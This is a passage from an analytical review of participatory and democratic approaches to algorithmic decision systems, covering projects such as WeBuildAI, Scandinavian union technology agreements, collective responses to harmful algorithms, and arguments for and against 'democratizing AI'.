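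Some of these changes in participants' views are welcome. A person who starts to think about other people's needs has arguably learned something, and WeBuildAI let participants retrain their models for that reason. More awkwardly, the method used to ask people for their views also affects the result. One member of staff at 412 Food Rescue produced a model that favoured short travel times when comparing pairs of recipients, but wrote a rule by hand that favoured poorer areas. Whoever chooses the method can therefore influence the result, perhaps without meaning to.

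It is hard to tell how many projects are beyond the research stage. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, built an open atlas of participatory AI initiatives from public documents because claims of participation had multiplied and were hard to track. Such documents probably record who took part better than what the participants changed.

### Participants with power of their own

*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) leaves the trade-offs to designers instead of letting participants vote, but it requires the designers to study stakeholders' values first. The designers then build prototypes, agree with the community on how to test them, and refine them in use. Finally, they check whether people accept the algorithm and how it affects the community, as well as how accurate it is.

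The designers tried this on Wikipedia, with a tool that recommended new members to WikiProjects, which are groups of volunteer editors working on a topic. Organisers mostly wanted experienced editors, while Wikipedia as a whole needed to keep its beginners. The designers ranked the two kinds of newcomer separately so that one would not crowd out the other. Organisers invited 34% of the experienced newcomers and 32% of the inexperienced ones. The designers had surveyed organisers but relied on earlier research for what newcomers wanted, so the newcomers, whom the algorithm ranked, again had the least direct say. The stakes for them were low, since the worst outcome was not getting an invitation.

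Researchers cannot easily ignore Wikipedia's editors. Editors' resistance has stopped studies before completion, and researchers who disrupt the community can lose their editing privileges under the site's policy. It was therefore prudent as well as considerate for Zhu and colleagues to discard any design that some stakeholders strongly objected to, such as one that would send invitations automatically.

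Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, studied participants with much higher status. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, and by the early 2000s there were too many to read. In one tobacco case, 25 archivists and lawyers spent six months on about 200,000 White House emails that a keyword search had picked out. They had no time to check the other 19.8 million records. Jason Baron, director of litigation at the US National Archives, asked for help from the organisers of a government-run research conference on text search.

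From 2006 to 2011, teams of computer scientists tested their methods on invented lawsuits. In 2008 the organisers gave experienced litigators the new role of acting as a team's client. The litigators explained what made a document relevant, answered questions and made the final decisions about the samples used to score the teams. They criticised teams that asked poor questions or cared more about their own technique than about the job. Checking the results also taught the lawyers that human reviewers had made "flagrant errors". Lawyers first used the technology in a civil case in 2012, and it has since spread across the US court system.

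Delgado and colleagues think this success was "partially enabled" by the similar professional status of the lawyers and computer scientists. They also credit the role-play, the organisers' refusal to simplify the task, and the fact that a lawyer had started the project. Lawyers had established rules for what counted as a proper search, which gave them a standard to hold the computer scientists to. A welfare claimant who thinks a score is unfair may have no comparable standard to cite.

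One case cannot separate these causes, but the other projects suggest that leverage matters. In each, the designers needed the cooperation of people who were free to withhold it. 412 Food Rescue depends on donors, drivers and recipient organisations continuing to take part. Wikipedia's editors can shut researchers out, and lawyers and judges could have declined to use the new software. A student at Centennial has little freedom to refuse, and a parent under investigation by a child-protection agency has even less.

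The evidence therefore mostly concerns people who already had some power, and it gives little reason to think that a design process can create power for those who have none. Even the legal project did not include the plaintiffs and defendants whose cases might depend on the documents. The methods could still help weaker groups, though. If tenants or students won a right to decide by other means, such as a law or a strike, they would still need to turn many opinions into one rule, and WeBuildAI offers a way to do that.

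### When people dislike every option

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) argues that collecting preferences can fail people even when the system counts every preference correctly. Its example is San Francisco, where from 2011 families could rank as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked. An algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as far as capacity and some priority rules allowed. The school district hoped for more diverse classrooms, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign it.

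Families started from unequal positions. Ranking schools well took time, because parents had to tour them and search disorganised websites. Parents without a car couldn't realistically choose a distant school, because there were few bus routes. Advantaged parents shared information and tended to favour the same few schools, which often had more white and well-off pupils. According to Robertson and Salehi, the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

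The district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that children had to leave their communities to reach a good school, and called for high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods that lacked them. Parents who agreed could not express this on the form, because they could only rank existing schools.

The best reply is that San Francisco's parents were using an algorithm they had not helped design. They could rank schools but had no say over how the system turned rankings into places. Robertson and Salehi themselves suggest letting families comment on those rules, and they cite WeBuildAI as a model. They accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources. They want families to discuss which factors the system should consider, with tools that show what a change would do. In 2014, a doctoral student's simulations helped persuade the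 district's policymakers to reject a proposal that would have set back equal access, and parents could use the same kind of evidence.

This reply works when a better list of options would solve the problem. If the list leaves out something people care about, designers can add it, as the committee in *Komitee Equal Shares* does when it chooses its own values. The reply doesn't help much with the Advisory Council's demand, because good schools in poor neighbourhoods cost money and a team designing an assignment algorithm has no budget for them.

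People who reject the algorithm itself are easier to accommodate, at least technically. A ballot could include "none of these", and the institution would not run the system if that option won. The WeBuildAI models could only rank recipients, so nobody could use them to vote against having an algorithm. A programmer could add the option quickly, but the institution would have to agree beforehand to accept the result.

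## The case that participation must go deeper than consultation

An institution that let participants reject every option, and accepted the result, would be very unusual. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, by Fernando Delgado and three co-authors, reviewed 80 projects that researchers had described as participatory, and participants could not rule out AI in any of them. Many supporters of participation accept findings like this. They believe participation can shift power towards the people being assessed, but that most projects called participatory only consult them.

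### Work, consultation and justice

*Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) divides participation into work, consultation and justice. Here, work means the labour people contribute to machine learning, often without knowing it. For example, ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, laid the foundations for most image recognition. Hundreds of thousands of people took the pictures, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled them. People who contribute this way have little power over the terms. By this definition, even Centennial's students took part in the Early Alert System, because the college built it from student records.

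Participation as consultation is short and occasional. For example, some cities require a workshop with residents before they approve a construction project. The experts can hold the workshop, get the permit and ignore what the residents said.

In "participation as justice", designers and communities form long-term partnerships to deal with the causes of harm. One of the paper's examples is a residents' association at Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn, which defeated its landlord's plan for facial recognition. The tenants won a kind of justice, but this is an odd example of designing together because they stopped the system from outside the design process.

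Sloane and colleagues warn machine-learning researchers against participation-washing, which means presenting token or extractive involvement as if it gave people a real say. They had seen it in other fields, such as international development, where powerful agencies manufacture local communities' consent.

They think machine learning is especially prone to it because companies make money by building a product once and selling it in many places at little extra cost. A company might consult nurses at one hospital while developing a tool, but consulting them at every hospital that buys it would be expensive, so the nurses' influence fades as the product spreads. This argument fits software companies better than it fits a college that builds a model for its own students and could talk to them at any time.

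### Taking knowledge and returning nothing

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, show that participation has often benefited mainly the people who organised it. In the 1970s and 1980s, large American companies involved office workers in designing office technology because this improved the products and saved time and money, whether or not the workers benefited. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators in Africa ruled through local chiefs and claimed that their rule was legitimate because local people took part in government.

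ImageNet fits this pattern too. More than 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers in 167 countries helped check its roughly 14 million images. Researchers who publish datasets like this often fail to discuss the workers, who also lack the usual protections for research participants. Turkopticon, by contrast, is a tool that benefits Mechanical Turk workers by letting them support one another and assess the people who hire them.

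Birhane and colleagues also argue that people must know they are participating, which conflicts with the idea that unwitting labour counts as participation. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Sloane and colleagues use the broad definition to make developers recognise what they owe to the people whose data they use. The narrow definition is safer for judging an institution that assesses people, because under the broad one Centennial could say that every student had participated.

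*Power to the People?*, which had six Google or DeepMind employees among its seven authors, supports expanding participation. It asks organisers to consider what participants get in return, how much power they gain and how long the relationship will last.

### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado and the other reviewers measured how common shallow participation was. They searched computing and AI conference papers for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" alongside terms for AI, then searched again with broader terms taken from the first results. They kept papers that described the design of an AI system and used participatory techniques, and excluded those that only called for participation or criticised it.

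Two of them coded each paper on four questions. They also used a scale that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them, and finally letting them own the process. The numbers below are out of 80 projects, and a project can be counted more than once.

| Question | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why involve people? | To improve the user experience (80); to fit the system to their preferences and values (52) | To shape the system's scope and purpose (8) |
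| What can they influence? | The user interface (80) | The model, such as its inputs or decision thresholds (8); whether to use AI at all (0) |
| Who takes part? | People the project leaders picked (74) | People found through relationships with a community (6); community members involved from start to finish (3) |
| What form does it take? | Surveys, interviews, role-play and other ways of collecting preferences or values (68) | More than one session with the same people (18); early discussion of how the participation itself should work (0) |

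The review gives no single figure for projects that only consulted. The nearest is that 57 of the 80, or 71%, collected people's preferences or values once and asked them for nothing else. (In a later paper Gautam says that ten projects let people set the scope and purpose, but the review's figure is 10%, which is eight projects.)

The finding that no participants could rule out AI is limited evidence, because the reviewers kept only papers that described the design of an AI system. A project whose participants rejected AI at the first meeting would probably not have qualified, and the reviewers acknowledge that these were "AI projects" by definition. The finding that only eight projects let people shape the purpose is better evidence, because nothing in the search would have excluded others that did.

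### Proxies for the people affected

Many projects did not involve the affected people directly, and some used stand-ins. Teachers played children in the design of an educational robot, and actors played patients for a health-counselling bot. One technology company consulted employees who shared a background with the intended users, although the interviewee who described this admitted that such employees might be unusual in other ways.

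Other teams put user researchers between the participants and the engineers. This helped people who did not know how the technology worked, but kept the two sides apart. One interviewee on the technical side said, "I hardly got to talk to them at all". A third kind of proxy was a model trained on someone's choices, as in WeBuildAI.

A proxy is sometimes reasonable, for example when a small child cannot assess a robot's design. But it is risky, because the people who choose the proxy also choose whose interests the proxy will express. A teacher may know what helps a class run smoothly but misjudge what a pupil would object to.

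### The researchers' reasons

The reviewers invited 23 researchers who had written these papers to an interview, and 12 accepted. They mostly attributed limited participation to time, money and instructions from superiors. Company researchers had to fit their projects to performance targets set by senior management. Academics needed to publish quickly, win tenure and find funding, and some projects had to fit into a semester. One researcher had started with people who were easy to contact and regretted leaving out the people the system was supposed to benefit.

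*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the same research, describes an additional problem in government projects. Legislation had required some agencies to use risk-assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss how to use a tool but not whether to use one.

Some interviewees argued that a little participation was better than none. One, whose participatory work often amounted to two hours, said that full participation would mean having people come to the office and make every decision, so that "they don't have a life to live". The reviewers call this a straw man. They add that participation can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful.

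The practical reasons are believable but incomplete. Limited time and money explain why a project held one workshop instead of six, but not why the people at that workshop could not reject the project, since a vote at the end of a meeting takes almost no time or money. Such a vote would threaten the institution's control, and only the accounts of legal mandates and management targets address that.

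### Other counts, before and since

Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, used Arnstein's ladder to analyse recent research and similarly found that most projects informed or consulted people but did not make them partners or hand over control. According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, they also found many papers in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions, which resembles the rung Arnstein called therapy.

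Corbett and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from many papers how much power participants had. This limits both reviews, since reviewers can only code what is in a paper. Both reviews appeared at the same conference in 2023 and covered much the same literature, so they are probably not independent.

Mushkani found a very different pattern in the largest later collection, a 2026 catalogue of 131 participatory AI projects. People had a role in formulating the problem in 85 of them (65%). Communities led 39 of the projects, and only six were public consultations.

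Most of this contrast probably comes from the inclusion rules. Mushkani admitted only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which excluded much of what the 2023 reviewers had counted. Front-line staff also counted as participants, so a project could qualify without involving anyone it assessed. Mushkani warns against using the numbers to measure how common each kind of participation is. The catalogue suggests that deeper participation exists in dozens of places, but not that it has become more typical since 2023.

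More recent commentary doesn't settle the matter either. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, relies on a review of 80 initiatives, apparently the one from 2023.

### Five conditions for deeper participation

Together, the critics set five conditions for participation. People would join before the institution sets the goal, and not using the system would remain an option. They would get pay and technical help. The institution would have to respond to what they said, and their role would continue after launch. Some projects have met one or two of these conditions, with mixed results.

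**Joining before the goal is fixed.** *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with five researchers and a study of how 37 AI projects recruited participants. One project was a worker-led campaign that collected data from other workers to investigate how algorithmically set wages affected their conditions. Because the campaign was their own, the workers could ask what they wanted. It gave them evidence about the pay algorithm that they could use in a dispute, but no say in how the algorithm works.

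A project can fail if stakeholders join it late. One researcher who was interviewed described a partnership with a non-profit that broke down just before the algorithm was due to launch, even though the chief executive had been enthusiastic at the start. The researcher thought that the non-profit's staff should have attended far more of the meetings, including the technical ones.

**Keeping the option not to deploy.** Another non-profit in the same study decided not to use the finished algorithm in its daily work, but it benefited anyway because the research had helped with important administrative tasks and community services. Institutions might be less afraid of a "no" if they knew that a project could be worthwhile without a launch. But the institution made the decision here, so the case does not show what would happen if a community refused a system that the institution wanted.

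Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations need money for their staff, their participants and the extra work of coordination. One interviewee found this kind of project harder to fund than defence and security research. Some partners did receive funding, and some learned more about AI.

Pay does not guarantee any control, as two paid workers among the 12 people interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* illustrate. One was a mental-health expert who labelled therapy sessions for an AI company. She or he was glad to take part, and could turn down a session that was too distressing and get another. The other was a content moderator whose employer had described the job as possibly "slightly challenging". She then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country and had no way to withdraw her consent. Even the expert's freedom to refuse applied only to individual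 tasks, and did not extend to what the company did with the results.

An institution with a duty to answer would have to respond to each recommendation and give reasons for rejecting it. AI projects that have accepted such a duty are hard to find. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the algorithms they use and invite feedback, but the invitation does not oblige them to reply. The Paris City Council has a permanent Citizens' Assembly that can propose legislation and monitor the city's policies. Tech Policy Press suggests that these could include policies on AI in public services. That would give residents a regular route to the council, but the right to make proposals does not by itself entitle them to a reasoned answer.

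This condition is rarely met, even though it would be cheap compared with years of paid meetings. That is another sign that cost is not the only obstacle.

In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners is building a system for reporting crises by voice. They plan to give community councils a role after launch, overseeing the system's data practices, updates and deployment. The OECD essay, written by a member of the team, describes this as an early experiment, so there are no results yet. Travel, translation and pay for the councils already cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. The author also worries about crises that need a faster decision than a council can make, and about who has the most influence within a community.

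Some systems don't last long enough for a continuing role to matter. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said non-profits were no longer using the tools built for them. Some researchers had moved to other universities, and some non-profits had changed how they collected data, which made the algorithms obsolete. Long-term funding might have kept some of these tools in use, but one interviewee said there was little money for maintenance.

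The proposal is plausible but largely untested. These examples come from different projects, and several involve organisations or workers, not people whom an institution was scoring. None shows what would happen if a welfare office or a college accepted all five conditions at once.

### Why an institution would agree

This view is weakest at explaining why an institution would accept these conditions, since good intentions are not enough. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI laboratories, found that practitioners believed participation helped make AI beneficial to society. But participation was expensive, the companies had no incentive to be open about using it, and participants ended up with no power over decisions.

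One argument for deeper participation is that it serves the institution's own interest. The OECD essay presents the cost as a form of insurance, because people may reject or stop using a system they had no part in governing. Boston's abandoned program for school start times is an example of such rejection. The Social Science Research Council also credits participation with building public legitimacy, although its subject is the global governance of AI.

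This gives an institution a reason to share power only with people who can reject its system, and Centennial's students cannot. An institution can also gain legitimacy without sharing power, since "We consulted the community" can become a justification for deployment, according to the OECD essay. An institution that only wants to look legitimate therefore has a good reason to stop at consultation, so this argument for deeper participation also helps explain participation-washing.

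Another answer is to change the incentives. Gautam blames weak participation on companies that profit from the spread of AI and can use people's involvement as a façade. Elmqvist and colleagues cite research arguing that participation needs investment in infrastructure comparable to what allowed commercial AI to grow. Funders could help by requiring project leaders to pay participants and meet them more than once, since the 2021 report on the interviews found that leaders had great freedom to decide who took part and how. But the conditions that would shift the most power are that an agency will change its goal, drop a system or answer its critics, and a researcher cannot promise these without the agency's agreement.

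The most convincing answer is that people have to force the institution to agree. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a "right to AI", claims that genuine participation emerges only when communities organise and demand a place in decision-making. Its model is Jane Jacobs, who campaigned for city neighbourhoods against large redevelopment schemes planned by experts. The Brooklyn tenants' victory supports this claim, as does Arnstein's evidence from Model Cities, where residents who gained significant power had nearly always demanded it.

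If they are right, though, the power comes from the organising, not from the design process. The group also has to keep up the pressure, because an institution can go back on its promises once people stop watching. *The urban right to AI* therefore calls for rights to audit a system and for "pause triggers", which would halt it under agreed conditions. These only work if the institution cannot ignore them, and a design team has no power to ensure that.

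## The case for authority held outside the design process

A college that invites students to help design a scoring system can also stop inviting them. Some critics therefore argue that the people being assessed need power that does not depend on the institution's goodwill. That power could come from a law, a union or their own ability to make a system unworkable.

### The argument from domination

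Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, borrow an idea from political philosophy. The subjects of a benevolent dictator may live well, but they have no guarantee that this will last and no control over whether it does. Philosophers call this domination. They object to it even when the dictator behaves well, because it leaves people open to abuse. Applied to algorithms, the argument runs as follows:

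1. Power over people is domination if its holder does not have to answer to them, however well the holder treats them.
2. Those who build and use an algorithm have power over the people it assesses, for example by deciding who gets a benefit.
3. In participatory design, the developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use.
4. Participants therefore depend on the developers' will, and participation alone leaves the domination in place.

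The argument depends mostly on the third premise. People cannot demand a place in a project, or make the developers act on what they say once they are included. Maas and Moreno Inglés compare this with voluntary codes of ethics. Each company does better by ignoring such a code, even though everyone would be better off if all companies complied.

The argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, so examples of participation that went well cannot refute it. Even 412 Food Rescue could have discarded its participants' algorithm the next day.

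Maas and Moreno Inglés go too far, though, when they write that participation leaves the distribution of power unchanged. People who have spent months on a project know how the system works and know one another, and they may have a public promise to point to. All of this could help them in a later dispute.

The comparison with a dictator is also loose, because a welfare office has to follow the law and a claimant can often appeal. Those limits come from outside the design process, which supports the general view, but they also show that domination is a matter of degree. A better appeals system might reduce it more than any design workshop would.

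### Remedies in law and ownership

The first remedy is to make participation compulsory. Under the recitals of the European Union's AI Act, companies are to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", which leaves the choice with the company. Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to place an independent person or body, trained in how to include stakeholders, in the design process. The law would not list who must attend, because the right people differ even between hospitals in the same country. This person or body would suggest whom to invite and check that the developers took the input into account. The developers would have to disclose the input and show how they had used it, and participants could contest the result.

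This would do more to ensure that people are consulted than to give them control over the decision. A college could follow every step, explain why it had rejected the students' advice and launch the system anyway. Maas and Moreno Inglés say elsewhere in the paper that real control would require, for instance, being able to refuse a system altogether, but their legal proposal includes no such power. They also leave open who would appoint the independent person. If the institution did, the people assessed would again depend on its goodwill.

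The second remedy is to change who owns the technology. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that a few corporations dominate AI because they own the means to produce it, above all computing power. They suggest exploring cooperatives owned by workers and other stakeholders, as well as the political theorist James Muldoon's plan for collective ownership at the most local level that works.

Collective ownership could suit a delivery app, because its drivers could own it. It helps much less where the public already owns the institution, as at Centennial, where public ownership gave students no say over the Early Alert System.

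### The union projects

The best historical evidence for outside authority comes from projects with Scandinavian trade unions. *Users and computers* (Kyng, 1996) describes these projects, several of which Kyng, a Danish computer scientist, worked on. Around 1970, unions bargained over matters like pay and hours but left technology to management, assuming that technical questions had one best solution. Workers were increasingly unhappy with the results. Employers and unions had experimented with joint decision-making, but some of those experiments ended when shop stewards wanted to go beyond the limits management had set.

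The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union then ran its own research project on planning methods. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without employers. Workers would use resources they controlled to study a planned computer system, reach their own view of it and then negotiate with management. The Swedish DEMOS project, which began in 1975, and the Danish DUE project took the same approach.

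Researchers in this tradition distrusted joint projects. Kraft and Bansler explain in *The Collective Resource Approach* (1992) that these researchers advised unions to join a management project group only if the unions also ran their own parallel group. Otherwise, the workers' representatives were likely to become "hostages" with no real influence.

The unions also had political power, which the researchers needed. Bansler and Kraft (1994), in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*, quote an interview with Kyng about how an early Danish project got its grant. The government's Council of Technology was reluctant to fund research with labour. Kyng said it finally paid because the Social Democrats were in power and the union confederation had unofficially warned that the council would otherwise get new members.

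### What the agreements gave workers

The projects led to agreements between unions and employers about new technology. In Norway, a general agreement on computer systems let workers elect shop stewards, known as data stewards, to follow management's plans on the union's behalf.

The agreements gave workers limited power. Under the Danish one, an employer had to notify employees of planned changes and hear their response, but employees could not veto the plan. If discussion failed, either side could call in outside mediators, but workers could not strike, because strikes were illegal while a collective agreement was in force. Swedish law was similar. According to the description of the research project *Work, unions and co-determination 1979 and 1981*, unions had a right to information and negotiations on almost every important question, after which the employer could decide as it liked.

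On Arnstein's ladder this is consultation. It was a better kind than most participatory AI projects offer, because the employer could not skip it and the workers had their own organisation to prepare their case. But some of the best-organised workers in the world, with around 90% of private-sector employees in unions, had secured only a right to be heard, with no power to decide.

In 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union set up the UTOPIA project, in which printers and researchers would design an alternative system for newspaper production, so that workers could demand something better than changes to management's plan. They built mock-ups of the new tools and planned a more democratic way of organising the work around them. Liber, a state-owned Swedish publisher, agreed to develop and sell the technology.

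The first test was at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. The managers bought the technology but refused to adopt the new way of working, which the journalists' union also opposed. The printers had helped design the tools but had gained no power over how the newspaper would use them.

### The dispute over what changed

Kraft and Bansler concluded that the approach had not had a major effect on daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They relied partly on Danish researchers, who had found that local unions lacked time and expertise and often joined after management had made the important decisions. In four Danish case studies, unions were mostly on the defensive, trying to slow down new technology or protect jobs.

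In their view, the national unions were part of the explanation. Union leaders had spent decades building a system of cooperation with employers, and local campaigns over technology threatened it. Workers and shop stewards were often reluctant too, because they generally trusted their managers.

Kyng replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). According to Bansler and Kraft, he treated their assessment as mere opinion and said the researchers had always understood the limits they worked under. Bansler and Kraft pointed to the Danish studies and to a long research project of their own. They admitted one error. Governments, not the national unions, had funded the early projects, which weakens their earlier claim that union leaders cut off the money once they saw what they were paying for.

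Kyng's own 1996 account lists several achievements. Unions came to see technology as a possible source of conflict with employers and signed agreements on that basis. Over 13 years, 300 to 500 people a year took a one-week course in Denmark on local union work and computers. That is at most 6,500 people in a confederation with 1.4 million members, although many were shop stewards who could pass on what they learned. The Nordic employers' association thought UTOPIA had served the unions so well that it decided to imitate the project.

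These two accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. The achievements Kyng describes mostly concern what unions knew and what they treated as negotiable, while Kraft and Bansler asked who controlled the work. Kyng also accepts that UTOPIA's strategy "basically failed in the implementation phase" and that conditions for this kind of work had worsened since the late 1980s. Neither side compared workplaces that had a technology agreement with similar ones that had none, so the size of any effect is unknown.

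The projects probably gave workers some power over the agenda. Technology had been management's business, and it became something a union could dispute, like wages or safety. The unions rarely turned this into control over the outcome. The Scandinavian principles, which Elmqvist and colleagues want to guide AI today, achieved no more than this even with strong unions behind them.

### Power built without an invitation

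People can also act against an algorithm without waiting for a design process or an agreement. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 documented cases in which people with no direct control over a system responded to harm from it. It sorts the 169 responses in those cases by how each one used power.

| Strategy | What people do | An example |
|---|---|---|
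| Protecting | Limit the harm to themselves or others, usually without changing the system | Amazon drivers brake twice at stop signs, once for the AI camera and once to see the junction |
| Pressuring | Push those in charge to change the system | Business owners send US regulators almost 700 complaints about how Yelp filters reviews |
| Strengthening | Gather knowledge and allies for later use | San Diego residents study the documents on "smart" streetlights and form a coalition |

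One response can do more than one of these. Chinese high-school students who unplugged the facial-recognition cameras in their classrooms protected themselves and made their objection hard to ignore.

Withholding data or labour puts the most pressure on a company when many people do it together. Uber and Lyft drivers who thought the companies' algorithms set fares too low agreed to turn off their apps at the same time. This made drivers seem scarce, and the software raised fares. The drivers did not need anyone's permission, and they did not need the algorithm explained because they already knew how it reacted to scarcity. They gained higher fares for a while but no lasting say in how the companies set pay, and DeVrio and colleagues note that unfair algorithmic pay has continued.

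The second case involves people who had no labour to withhold. In 2020, an algorithm determined A-level grades, which many students needed for university. Students and teachers protested in several countries, and the authorities replaced the algorithm's grades with ones chosen by teachers. This shows that a strike is not always necessary. But the students could see their grades, received them at the same time and had teachers on their side. The protest also came after the harm, and DeVrio and colleagues point out that the replacement grades still differed from the ones students would have received without the algorithm.

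Legal action can produce an order that the institution has to obey. US regulators, for example, made one company pay a fine and delete its data and the related AI models. People can also try to change the law. Three Californians who objected to how technology companies used their data proposed a ballot initiative on privacy, which more than 600,000 people signed and which later became law.

Outside audits give people evidence for a complaint, a lawsuit or a campaign. Twitter users suspected that the site's image-cropping tool was racially biased, tested it together and published what they found. Twitter changed how it used the tool. But after Elon Musk bought the company, it disbanded its AI ethics team, so users who find another problem may have nobody at the company to address it.

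DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure how well these responses work. They could include only cases that left some public trace, and a successful protest is more likely to leave one than a boycott that nobody joined. Their collection therefore shows what people can do, but it can't be used to estimate how likely they are to succeed.

### Where the argument is weakest

Most of these tactics work because the company needs something from the people using them. Uber, for example, loses money when drivers log off. But a welfare office may save money when people stop claiming benefits, so a boycott would hurt the claimants and could help the office's budget.

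Withholding data is no easier. The Early Alert System runs on records that students cannot keep from the college while they study there. A benefits claimant who withholds information risks losing the payment. DeVrio and colleagues recognise that some people cannot leave a system because their livelihood depends on it, and this is even more true of someone who needs benefits to pay the rent.

Auditing is also harder for the people assessed. Twitter users could upload pictures and see what the tool did with them, but Centennial's students could not see their own colour, let alone test how it would change if they were older or had started in another season. In Rotterdam, someone affected by the city's welfare-fraud algorithm requested the information behind the score, but one person's file reveals little about how the system treats everyone else.

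People affected by an algorithm also have to find one another. Food-delivery riders in China met in small chat groups, some of which grew into unofficial unions. But people whom an agency scores separately may never meet, and each may see a bad result as a personal failing. Gautam similarly argues that when AI personalises what each user sees, it is harder for people to notice that they share a problem.

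Even when people organise, the work falls on those with the least time and money to spare. DeVrio and colleagues found that the documented responses came largely from communities already more exposed to harm. These communities also had to turn their experience into evidence that officials accept.

### What could take a union's place

A Scandinavian union had members and money, it could employ its own experts, and employers had to deal with it. Claimants and students would probably need to get these advantages from different sources.

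Unions in welfare offices and colleges represent the staff, who may want different things from the people they assess. Even workers at the same newspaper can come into conflict over a new system, as two groups did at Aftonbladet. Kyng describes an Australian research centre, set up by the tax office and its employees' union, that gave the employees outside support during a ten-year computer project. A similar centre could help claimants study a scoring system, but only if claimants, or people answerable to them, chose what it investigated.

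An association of the people assessed would be closer to a union. The Atlantic Towers tenants in Brooklyn defeated facial recognition through such an association, although they were helped by living in the same place. Students share a campus, and a students' association, where one exists, could take up the issue. Benefit claimants would find it harder to organise. Many move on and off benefits, so their association would keep losing members and could not rely on their fees. Public money could fund it, but it would then need protection from the government it was criticising.

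A legal right could partly make up for a lack of bargaining power. Mushkani and colleagues distinguish their proposed right to AI from the rights to an explanation or to contest a decision. Those rights belong to individuals, so a student could use them to correct a wrong colour but not to question whether the college should predict dropout at all. The right to AI would let communities help shape a system's aims and its use of data. Works councils and the surveillance ordinances in Oakland and Detroit already put collective oversight into law in other settings. But a collective right is only useful if a group can exercise it, so it would not remove the need for an association.

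Courts are the best substitute for a strike, because one claimant with a good lawyer can sometimes win a ruling that protects thousands of people who never organized. But a judge can only decide whether the institution broke the law. If a model that predicts which students will drop out is legal but students do not want it, a lawsuit will not help them, and they would have to negotiate with the institution.

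Balch, following Wright, argues that working through the state and building new organisations outside it are each weak alone and work better together. That seems right for claimants and students. A law could require the institution to tell people that it scores them, fund an association to represent them and let that association suspend a system while an independent body reviews it. The duty to tell people would have to come first, because people can't organise against a score they don't know about.

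## The case against more public participation

Supporters of deeper participation and supporters of outside authority agree that people should have more power over the algorithms that assess them. The usual way to pursue that goal is to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes this approach on five grounds, and several later defences of participation respond directly to the paper.

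### Whether AI needs its own mandate

Some kinds of power, such as the power to coerce people or affect their lives pervasively, need democratic approval. Himmelreich argues that AI never has a pervasive effect by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant powers. A welfare office, for example, can stop a payment with or without software. If the office has a legitimate mandate, its software does not seem to need a separate one.

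Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply that social networks and search engines have their influence only because of their algorithms. This may be true, but it doesn't apply to a welfare office. Their point about governments is more useful. They cite a 2021 study of Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often developed algorithms on their own authority, without a policy choice by the government. A council that told an office to check for fraud may never have considered whom a model should flag. This evidence comes from one country, and it supports holding a council vote at least as well as holding a workshop with claimants.

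Himmelreich also considers wider participation redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. A law that requires watermarks on AI-generated text does not mean voters have agreed that companies may replace translators with AI. Ontario's new digital rules, for example, do not require colleges to tell students about a score.

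Existing governance is not enough. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that lawmakers struggle to keep up with the technology, and cites research showing that US policy responds more to industry and the highest earners than to the working and middle classes. But a better law could fill some of the gaps without any new form of participation.

### Who bears the cost

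Meetings take time and money, and Himmelreich argues that this creates injustices of its own. The most marginalised people have the least time, money and useful contacts, and may not be free to organise. A process open to everyone can therefore favour those who have the time and money to attend.

Wielinga and Buijsman largely accept this. They draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares repeated requests for marginalised people's help to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. People also may not be free to refuse when the invitation comes from the agency that pays their benefits. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern a system more than design it, because design takes more work. Even so, many people on unemployment benefits are unable to work and may be unable to do this work too, in which case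 somebody else would have to represent them.

*The urban right to AI* defends the expense of participation. Cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and they could do the same for AI in proportion to its risks. On this view, the expense should be weighed against the harm a bad system could cause, including lost trust and the work of fixing it. The principle is sound, but applying it would require figures for both.

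*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) shares the aim of making AI democratically legitimate but raises the concern that direct participation would be cumbersome and place a heavy burden on citizens. It proposes indirect democratic oversight instead, and suggests that people might be able to contest an AI system's decisions more easily than a bureaucracy's. Contesting a decision could help a student who was given the wrong colour, but would do less for one who objects to being scored at all.

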